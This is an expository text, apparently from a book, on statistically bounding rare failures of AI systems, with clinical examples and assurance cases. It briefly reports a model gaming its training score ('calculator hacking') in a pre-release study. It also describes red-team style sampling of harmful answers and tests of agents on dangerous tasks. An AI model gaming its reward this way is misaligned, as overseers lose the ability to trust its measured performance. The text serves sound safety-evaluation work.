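Some directed tests put the cause of a failure in every input. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, and had physicians check them. The invented details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

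Omar and colleagues found hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across six models and different prompts. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

These rates measure how often a model fails when a note contains a planted error. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, classes this kind of test as not resembling real use, because the error is intentional. Real notes do contain mistakes, though, so the failure can still matter. If one note in 1,000 named a medical test that doesn't exist, and a model elaborated on 66% of those, it would fail in this way on about one note in 1,500.

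A high hit rate is useful for comparing two versions of a system. Kaur's calculation showed that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes thousands of prompts per model. Detecting a fall from 53% to 23% takes about 40 cases per version. But the result shows only that the new prompt helps with planted falsehoods. The prompt could leave other failures unchanged or make them worse.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports a similar test in orthodontics, which again included GPT-4o but also somewhat newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Five models each answered 100 questions in May and June 2026, and 45 of the questions named something that doesn't exist, such as an imaginary brace or treatment protocol. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment.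 Most of the rest were citations that the researchers couldn't verify. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% for all hallucinations and from 10% to 16% for those that could change treatment, and no two models differed significantly on the second measure.

Allaf and Ozcan make clear that neither percentage is a failure rate in actual use. Their scoring rules largely confine serious failures to the 45 trick questions, so a test with twice as many trick questions would probably have produced about twice the rate. Their interval for the 13.0%, from 10.3% to 16.2%, treats the 500 responses as independent, although the models tended to fail seriously on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83. With five responses per question, this gives a design effect of 4.3, so an interval of about 8% to 20% would be more reasonable.

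### Hidden subgroups

A failure mode can also be limited to one kind of patient. Suppose that 5% of urgent letters concern pregnant patients and that the tool misses 40% of these letters but no others. The overall miss rate is then 2%, and a test of 60 urgent letters has a 30% chance of finding no misses. A bound on the overall rate would be correct but of little use to a pregnant patient, whose urgent letter has a 40% chance of being missed.

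Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures* (2022). The detector did better than radiologists overall, but the audit found a higher error rate in patients with abnormal bones, for example from Paget's disease.

If the subgroup is known, testers can sample it separately or change one characteristic at a time. Feier and colleagues changed the patient's demographic details in some scenarios and report 10–20% more errors on tasks about equity. Human reviewers found cases where a model changed its recommendation without a clinical reason, and the automated judge had missed some of them.

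Testers usually look for an unknown subgroup by reading the failures and asking what they have in common, which easily produces false patterns. Suppose the letter tool misses 5% of urgent letters at every one of the 12 clinics. If testers check five urgent letters per clinic, there is a 95% chance that at least one clinic has a miss, and that clinic's observed miss rate will be 20% or higher. Someone looking for a problem clinic would almost always find one, even though the true rate is the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues face the same difficulty because they defined "hard" cases as those on which the models had scored lowest, and they describe that analysis as potentially circular. Testers who discover a subgroup in one set of results therefore need fresh cases from it before they can state its failure rate.

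### Bounds for many modes at once

Suppose the developers run 50 separate trials for each of 20 failure modes and see no failures. For any one mode chosen in advance, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. But each of the 20 bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as one of them could be too low. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%.

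For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the developers can divide the 5% equally among them, which leaves 0.25% for each:

1 − 0.0025^(1/50) = 11.3%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 error rate by the number of failure modes, and it works even if the tests are related. With 20 modes, each test uses an error rate of 0.0025. Because this is 0.05 squared, getting back to a 5.8% bound takes exactly twice as many failure-free trials, 100 for each mode instead of 50. The number of trials per mode rises slowly after that. With 400 modes, 150 trials each would be enough for the same bound, although the total would be 60,000.

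The correction is unnecessary when the developers decide beforehand to release the tool only if all 20 modes pass their 50 trials without a failure. If any mode has a failure rate above 5.8%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing its trials, so the tool has less than a 5% chance of passing the whole test. If the tool passes, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that every mode's failure rate is at most 5.8%.

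The correction matters when some modes fail and the developers report only those that pass. If every mode had a true failure rate of 6%, each would have only a 4.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passed would be 60%. A brochure that advertised only that mode, with its bound of 5.8%, would be wrong. The table of six models and three modes has a milder form of the same problem. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval for each of the 18 rates without correcting for the number of intervals, so even if each interval were exact, we would expect about one of the 18 to miss the true rate.

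### Modes missing from the list

Developers can't show that their list of failure modes is complete by testing the modes on it, however many there are. Shebl and colleagues compared the failures listed by two hospital teams, which had analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, with incidents in the hospitals' reporting system. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure. The teams missed these failures even though they had mapped the main steps of the process correctly. Incident reports are also incomplete, since staff can report only what they notice.

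Automated checks can also miss failures they weren't written to detect. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026), a physician reviewed 30 outputs that had passed a set of safety rules and rated five as potentially harmful. All five involved errors in clinical reasoning, which the rules didn't cover.

Reviewers can check a random sample for any breach of the safety requirement, not just the listed failure modes. The resulting bound on the failure rate then covers unlisted modes too, as long as the reviewers recognise those failures. A clean result on every listed mode therefore can't replace this overall test.

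The overall test can't replace directed tests either. For the tool that misses 40% of urgent letters about pregnant patients, a random sample needs 149 urgent letters to have a 95% chance of including a miss. At the usual mix of urgent and non-urgent letters, the developers would have to collect about 2,500 in total. If they suspect the problem and choose letters about pregnant patients, six urgent ones are enough. The difference is larger for the handwriting problem, where a random sample from the archive needs 2,995 urgent letters and a directed test needs one photograph. Sahu and Carlan recommend directed testing when random testing doesn't find enough defects, and consider it most efficient when the same kinds of defect keep recurring.

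A failure that a directed test has found often takes less work to measure than one that nobody suspects. A clerk can count how many photographs of handwriting arrive in the ordinary post. Instead of judging thousands of letters, the panel then needs to judge only enough of these photographs to estimate what share are urgent and how many of those the tool misses.

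## Failures too rare to appear in the tests

A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 99% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but it will fail about ten times in a million uses. The same test result is also consistent with a much worse system. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.30%, which allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

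Whether such a rate matters depends on how widely people use the system and how much harm each failure does. At a hospital with 600 urgent letters a year, a letter tool with this rate would miss one about every 170 years on average. If 500 such hospitals used the tool, it would miss an average of three urgent letters a year across all of them. At the same rate, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

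### Testing on the largest scale available

Developers with millions of past conversations can run much larger tests than a hospital can. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with one model and had its successor write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real traffic after the release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

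Even so, the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 clean trials. At a billion replies a day, a failure at that rate would occur 30,000 times a day. For known kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts mostly tracked the real rates, but some were far off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the researchers' name for a way of gaming the training score. They predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved, and much less to changes in what users asked. The same graders produced both counts, so a failure they can't recognise is missing from both the forecast and the later count.

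### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could run enough failure-free tests to gain confidence in them. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out this problem in 1993, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of flight-critical aircraft electronics, which must have a failure probability no higher than one in a billion per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

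A Bayesian calculation that starts from ignorance is no more encouraging. Someone who treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees n trials without a failure should put the chance that the next n will also be free of failures at only about 50%. To be 95% sure of a million uses without a failure, that person would first have to see about 19 million trials without one.

The best-known illustration is a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate) to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test,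 the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by August 2020. Twenty million miles without a death would give an upper bound on the death rate of nearly 14 times the human rate. The calculation also assumes that the probability of a death is the same for every mile, but developers update their cars and move them to new cities during testing. By the end of a 12.5-year test, the developer will probably no longer be selling the car it tested.

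Littlewood and Strigini's argument is about testing alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that combine testing with something else. But each of these methods needs an assumption that we can't check using the failure-free trials.

### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its makers worked and how similar systems have performed. To use this knowledge in an ordinary Bayesian analysis, someone has to turn it into a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues point out that an expert who does this will probably add assumptions that nobody can justify.

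Conservative Bayesian inference, the method of Bishop and colleagues, requires much less. An expert only has to state, with confidence 1 − x, that the failure rate is at most y. The analyst then uses the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those consistent with this statement.

Suppose the expert is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if the expert is right, and the system fails every time if the expert is wrong. The expected failure rate, which is the probability that the next use fails, is then

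0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.009%.

Almost all of the expected failure rate comes from the expert's 10% doubt. Without any testing, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure to bring the expected rate down to 1 in 1,000.

Testing helps quickly, because a system that always fails can't pass even one trial. Let z be the failure rate if the expert is wrong. After n clean trials, the expected rate is

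[0.9(1 − y)ⁿy + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿz] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ],

and the analyst chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. For n = 1,000, the worst z is about 1 in 880. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would do less damage. The expected rate comes to 1.39 in 10,000. Someone who started from ignorance would expect about 10 in 10,000 after the same test, so the partial belief improves the result by a factor of seven.

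The expected rate of 139 failures in a million uses is an average over two quite different situations. In the worst case that the method assumes, a million uses will produce about 100 failures if the expert was right and about 1,140 if the expert was wrong, and after the clean test there is still a 3.8% chance that the expert was wrong.

The 90% is itself a judgement, so the method may only move the guesswork to an earlier stage. The table shows how much this judgement matters when the claimed rate is 1 in 10,000. Each entry is the worst-case expected number of failures in 10,000 uses.

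| Expert's confidence | Before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 101 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1,001 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.78 | 1.28 |

Bishop and colleagues accept that the method needs expert judgement, and consider this inevitable. They argue that the expert has to supply only one number, and can state it openly for a regulator to dispute. Zhao and colleagues add that this number can come from the share of similar systems, approved on similar evidence, that later proved as good as claimed. As the table shows, a wrong number also matters less as clean trials accumulate.

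This answers the worry about hidden assumptions better than the worry about overconfidence. Strigini (2025) observes in the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. The letter tool's developers have no track record of similar tools to draw on, and their test leaves a miss rate of 7.6% possible for adults, so they could hardly claim 90% confidence in a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

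Strigini recommends adding a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. If the expert in the example is also certain that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100, the expected rate before testing falls from 10% to about 0.11%. The extra claim stops helping after about 100 trials without a failure, because by then the z that gives the worst result is already below 1 in 100.

The expected rate never drops below the y that the expert named, however many clean trials follow, because the worst-case prior puts no probability on anything lower. Bishop and colleagues can remove this lower limit if the expert thinks the system may have no faults. Suppose the expert splits the 90% into a 50% chance of no faults and a 40% chance of a rate above zero but no higher than 1 in 10,000. The expected rate is then 0.81 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean trials and 0.27 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials.

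Such a belief is reasonable for a simple program that engineers have checked line by line, but hardly for a neural network that processes free text. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence partly on a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This subsystem could be simple enough not to need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

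When Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was being licensed, the software that was to shut down the reactor in an emergency had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the weaker figure for the software based on its design and analysis, and extensive testing after the licence supported it with high confidence. Showing 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, whereas 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 46,000.

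### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close each clean trial came to failing. Many systems work with probabilities internally, so testers can sometimes see that one letter had a 1% chance of going unflagged and another a one-in-a-million chance, even though the tool flagged both. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to forecast the riskiest query a model will meet in use.

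1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Keep the ten queries with the highest p.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, the highest scores in many kinds of data lie close to a straight line.
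4. Fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

If the line is straight, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the letter tool's developers had 1,000 urgent letters, and that the riskiest letter in a typical 100 had a 0.01% chance of a miss and the riskiest in all 1,000 had a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18 for 10,000 letters, a 0.56% chance of a miss. Doing so once more gives 3.89 for 100,000 letters, a chance of about 2%. The developers would forecast this even though no letter they had seen had a chance above 0.1%.

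Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

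The average error looks much worse, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a large factor can still be a small absolute difference. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for useful content, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

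None of these experiments went beyond three orders of magnitude, and in all of them the test queries came from the same source as the queries in simulated use. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they couldn't check this.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real users' prompts that a public collection had marked as toxic. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of its highest probability was too low for all eleven models, although simulated use had only about eight times as many prompts as the test. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

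They trace the errors to three causes. With only a few top scores to fit, chance shifts the line, usually towards forecasts that are too high. The true curve may also bend away from a straight line in either direction. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that the test lacks, since this makes the forecast too low. The letter tool's problem with photographs of handwriting is an example. Typed letters all score as safe, so a line through their scores looks safe at any scale. Drawing the line in a better way wouldn't help, because the scores contain no information about photographs.

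Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the system instead, by training it until its near misses predict its worst failures. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a median factor of about three. But a developer who trains the system this way has to repeat any tests that the old version passed.

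Some researchers instead extrapolate from a few runs of each case to many. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n runs per case determine only n facts about how failure probabilities vary between cases. One run of each letter gives the average miss rate, and a second run adds the average of each letter's squared miss rate. With one run and an average of 5%, the share of letters missed at least once in 100 runs could be anything from 5%, if the tool always misses the same letters, to 99.4%, if every letter has the same 5% chance of being missed on each run. A second run of each letter would separate these two extremes, but not the many possibilities in between. Testing more letters without running each one more often doesn't remove this limit, so a forecast for 100 runs depends on the curve the analyst chose to fit.

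### Sampling failures more often than they occur

When the same prompt can produce many different answers, a bad answer may be so rare that ordinary sampling never finds it. Importance sampling makes the estimate from a second model that gives bad answers more often, and corrects for the difference with weights. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Testers draw k answers from the second model, and the estimate is

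(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the bad answers.

Suppose the real model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the second model makes every bad answer 5,000 times as likely, so that half its answers are bad. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 250 will be bad, and each counts as 1/5,000. The estimate of the real model's rate is 250/(5,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were bad.

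Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to small language models, using deliberately altered copies as the second models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with the most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

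The 74% depends on an automated judge, though, and false alarms matter much more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give one to 63% of requests. A test for failures that occur once in 100,000 answers needs a judge that raises false alarms less often than that. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can distort their estimates.

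Importance sampling also goes wrong when the second model doesn't make some of the real model's failures more likely. Suppose the example has two kinds of bad answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the second model makes the first kind 5,000 times as likely but leaves the second kind unchanged. In about 97.5% of tests with 500 answers, the second kind doesn't appear, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 2.5%, it usually appears once, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 20 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer runs only one, and a test that missed the second kind looks normal. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for a second model that makes all the bad answers more likely by similar factors.

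The published checks can't rule out this problem at very low rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and left out requests where none of those answers was a failure. Some of their estimates are far lower than 1 in 10,000. One is about 5 in a trillion, which no ordinary sample of practical size could confirm.

Each estimate also applies to a single prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without changing their meaning, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. They combined their estimates with extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among new prompts, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into a test set and a set representing later use. Nearly all the new prompts must therefore have been rewordings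 of requests already in the test set.

The method is of limited use to a hospital. It needs access to the model's internal workings, which suppliers of commercial systems rarely give. It also addresses randomness in the model's answers, whereas the letter tool's rare failures come mostly from rare letters. If the tool answers only "urgent" or "routine", and its developers can read the probability it gives to each word, they know its chance of marking a particular urgent letter "routine" without sampling its answers, but they still don't know which letters will arrive.

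### Adding up the failures found

Importance sampling gives an estimate that may be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the true failure probability for a given prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of a whole answer. Because the model gives only one answer each time, the probabilities of the different harmful answers that a search has found add up to at most the total probability of a harmful answer.

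If a search finds two harmful answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 2 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, the prompt's failure probability is at least 3 in 100,000. That definitely breaks a requirement of at most 1 in 100,000, so no confidence level is needed. The search method doesn't matter, because missing other harmful answers only makes the sum smaller.

The same sum can't show that a model is safe. If the search finds no harmful answers, the lower bound is zero, a bound that holds for every model. For an upper bound, the search would also have to account for nearly all the harmless answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a search can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

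Nazeri and colleagues make the search easier by assuming that an answer that has become harmful stays harmful. They can then stop partway through an answer and count all its continuations as harmful. This assumption is reasonable for forbidden content but less reasonable for clinical notes. A note that begins "no known allergies" may continue "except to penicillin", and no one can tell that a fact has been left out until the note ends. The search would then have to work with complete notes, each of which is extremely improbable, and the lower bound might be too small to be useful. The bound would also be too high if the classifier that labels answers as harmful mislabeled a harmless one.

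### Agents that act in many steps

An agent's failures can depend on what happened several steps earlier in its task. Some safety tests measure whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, so completing it counts as a safety failure. Because agents rarely complete the whole task, testers divide it into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. If the agent never passes any milestone, testers have seen no safety failure at any step, but they haven't observed the whole task.

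*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clean test record supports depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent makes B attempts, each a single try at one of k milestones, and passes each try with probability p. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all k in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ when p is small. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

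One analysis uses a published test in which two older Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The aim is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If failures erase all progress, the 40 failed runs support this claim for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10 attempts.

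Both figures depend on the assumption that the chance of passing a milestone never rises above the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with a shared cause. In it, a hidden condition holds in 8.8% of deployments, and the agent passes every milestone in those deployments and none in the others. If each milestone were tested separately in fresh deployments, each would have a pass rate of 8.8%. Multiplying the four rates gives a 0.006% chance of passing all four in a row, but the true chance is 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times higher.

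The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that the prepared states are no harder to continue from than the states it reaches on its own. The milestone tests don't check these assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones were lower than agents' success rates on the whole task.

The usual worry with a clinical agent is that one wrong step may be enough to cause a failure. If an agent takes 20 steps and each has at most a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 2%. This limit holds even if the errors share a cause, because shared causes make errors coincide, which can only lower the total. But the 0.1% figure must be correct for the situations the agent actually gets into, including those that follow an unusual but correct step. Testers who prepare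 each situation by hand may leave those out, while complete runs of the agent would include them as often as they occur.

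## Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The letter tool's developers have a test result, a guess at how alike letters from one clinic are, a check on their reviewer and a filter for letters about children. An assurance case sets out how such pieces combine to support one claim, so that a hospital or regulator can see what the claim depends on and challenge any part of it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers introduced the idea in the 1970s and gave it its present structure in the 1990s. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations now require an assurance case.

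### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is structured as a tree. The top is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Subclaims support it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. An argument explains why the subclaims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. The claim holds only for the version, users and setting specified in the context. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses "goal" for a claim and "solution" for evidence.

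A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence too weak for the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If the letter tool's reviewer had skipped half of the letters, that would undercut the developers' claim. Thirty misses in a new batch of 100 urgent letters would rebut it. A single miss would rebut the claim that the tool catches every urgent letter, but not a claim that allows for some misses.

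A step in the argument is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive where possible. This usually means adding a side claim that the subclaims leave nothing out, which needs its own evidence. If the developers don't yet have that evidence, they can enter a placeholder claim, "something missing here", to remind everyone of the gap.

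### A case for the letter tool

Suppose the developers claim that version V of the tool, with children's letters filtered out, fails to flag at most 8.1% of the urgent letters that reach it. The table shows the subclaims they need and how adding each one changes the upper bound.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Upper bound so far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flagged all 60 urgent letters at its first attempt | Test log | 4.9% |
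| Results within a clinic have a correlation of at most 0.2 | Earlier tests or a cautious guess | 6.9% |
| The reviewer catches at least 90% of misses | 18 of 20 planted misses found | 7.6% |
| Urgent adult letters in use resemble those tested | Comparison with the incoming post | 7.6%, now for adult letters in use |
| At most 0.5% of urgent letters reaching the tool concern children | Count of letters that get past the filter | 8.1% |
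| The hospital runs version V | Release records | 8.1% |

The first two rows cover the test count, the third covers scoring, and the fourth and fifth cover representativeness. The case also needs a side claim that nothing else could make the bound wrong. If all of these claims are true, the last step is only arithmetic, so any doubt has to be about one of the claims.

Several rows are open to doubt. The check on the reviewer does not rule out a sensitivity of 72%, and allowing for that raises the final bound to about 10% and lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%. The fourth row is weaker still, because a clinic that sends photographs of handwriting would undermine it. The developers would then have to add evidence by testing such photographs, or narrow the claim by adding to the context that a clerk reads them.

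Even a sound case for the 8.1% figure doesn't show that it is acceptable, because that depends on what happens after a miss. Some argument templates for machine learning components therefore start from the harm. According to Paterson and colleagues, the template of Dong and colleagues combines a structured search for hazards with fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the smaller events that would cause it and combines their probabilities.

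Suppose the hospital will accept a delay for at most 1% of its urgent letters, and that a clerk who skims the routine pile catches 80% of the letters the tool missed. A patient is delayed only if both fail, so the bound on delays is 8.1% × 20%, or 1.6%. To meet the hospital's limit, the developers would have to lower the tool's bound to 5%. They would also need evidence that the clerk's 80% applies to the letters the tool misses, because both could easily miss an urgent line at the end of a long letter.

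Paterson and colleagues criticise this and two similar templates for not explaining how building a model supplies the evidence. Their own method is meant to provide that explanation.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York that developers follow while they build the system. For each stage, it provides an argument template that they fill in with their own requirements, data and results.

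| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; validation results | The measurable requirements capture what the component's requirements intended |
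| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Requirements; development and internal test data | A model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The way the model was developed is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; verification data; requirements | Test results and, where possible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on inputs not used in development |
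| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions | A log of assumptions; platform checks; integration test results | The installed component still meets its safety requirements |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. In stage 1, engineers start from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that they would accept from a careful human driver. From this they derive a requirement that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.

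Stage 2 combines this requirement with two others, on false detections and position, into one standard score for object detectors, which must be at least 0.90. A combined score can hide a failure, because precise positioning can make up for missed signs. The developers therefore have to show that any model that scores 0.90 also meets each of the three original requirements. The score must stay at or above 0.90 in rain, fog and glare, in different light, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.

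In stage 3, the team finds that its images come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, so it removes signs that British roads don't have. It also finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. The six conditions have three or four levels each, giving up to 1,728 combinations, and the data are supposed to cover every workable one. Ruling out a miss rate of 5% in one combination takes 59 frames without a miss, so doing it in all of them could take about 102,000 frames. This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but successive frames of one sign are far from it. AMLAS leaves the number of trials to the developers, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

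Verification in stage 5 uses data that the developers haven't seen. The people who collect it deliberately include many difficult but realistic inputs, such as half-hidden signs in fog. This is a directed search, so an assurance case that includes a failure rate, like the letter tool's, also needs a random sample or weights from the operational profile.

In Stage 6, the team checks that installation hasn't changed the model's behaviour. The car's small computer needs a compressed version of the detector that stores numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that version. The letter tool could have a similar problem if a hospital's records system cut letters off after two pages.

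AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern. Researchers, including some who helped develop AMLAS, have applied it to emergency braking, wildfire alerts and medical systems. These studies show that developers can follow the method, but they do not yet show that following it makes systems safer.

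### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It chooses among 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned from records of how clinicians had treated past patients, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

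That work gave some evidence that the recommendations were effective but little evidence about their safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Paul Festor and others, including Komorowski, applied parts of AMLAS to the system. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. They then looked for these hazards at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

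| Hazard | Decision points where it could arise | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid already | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

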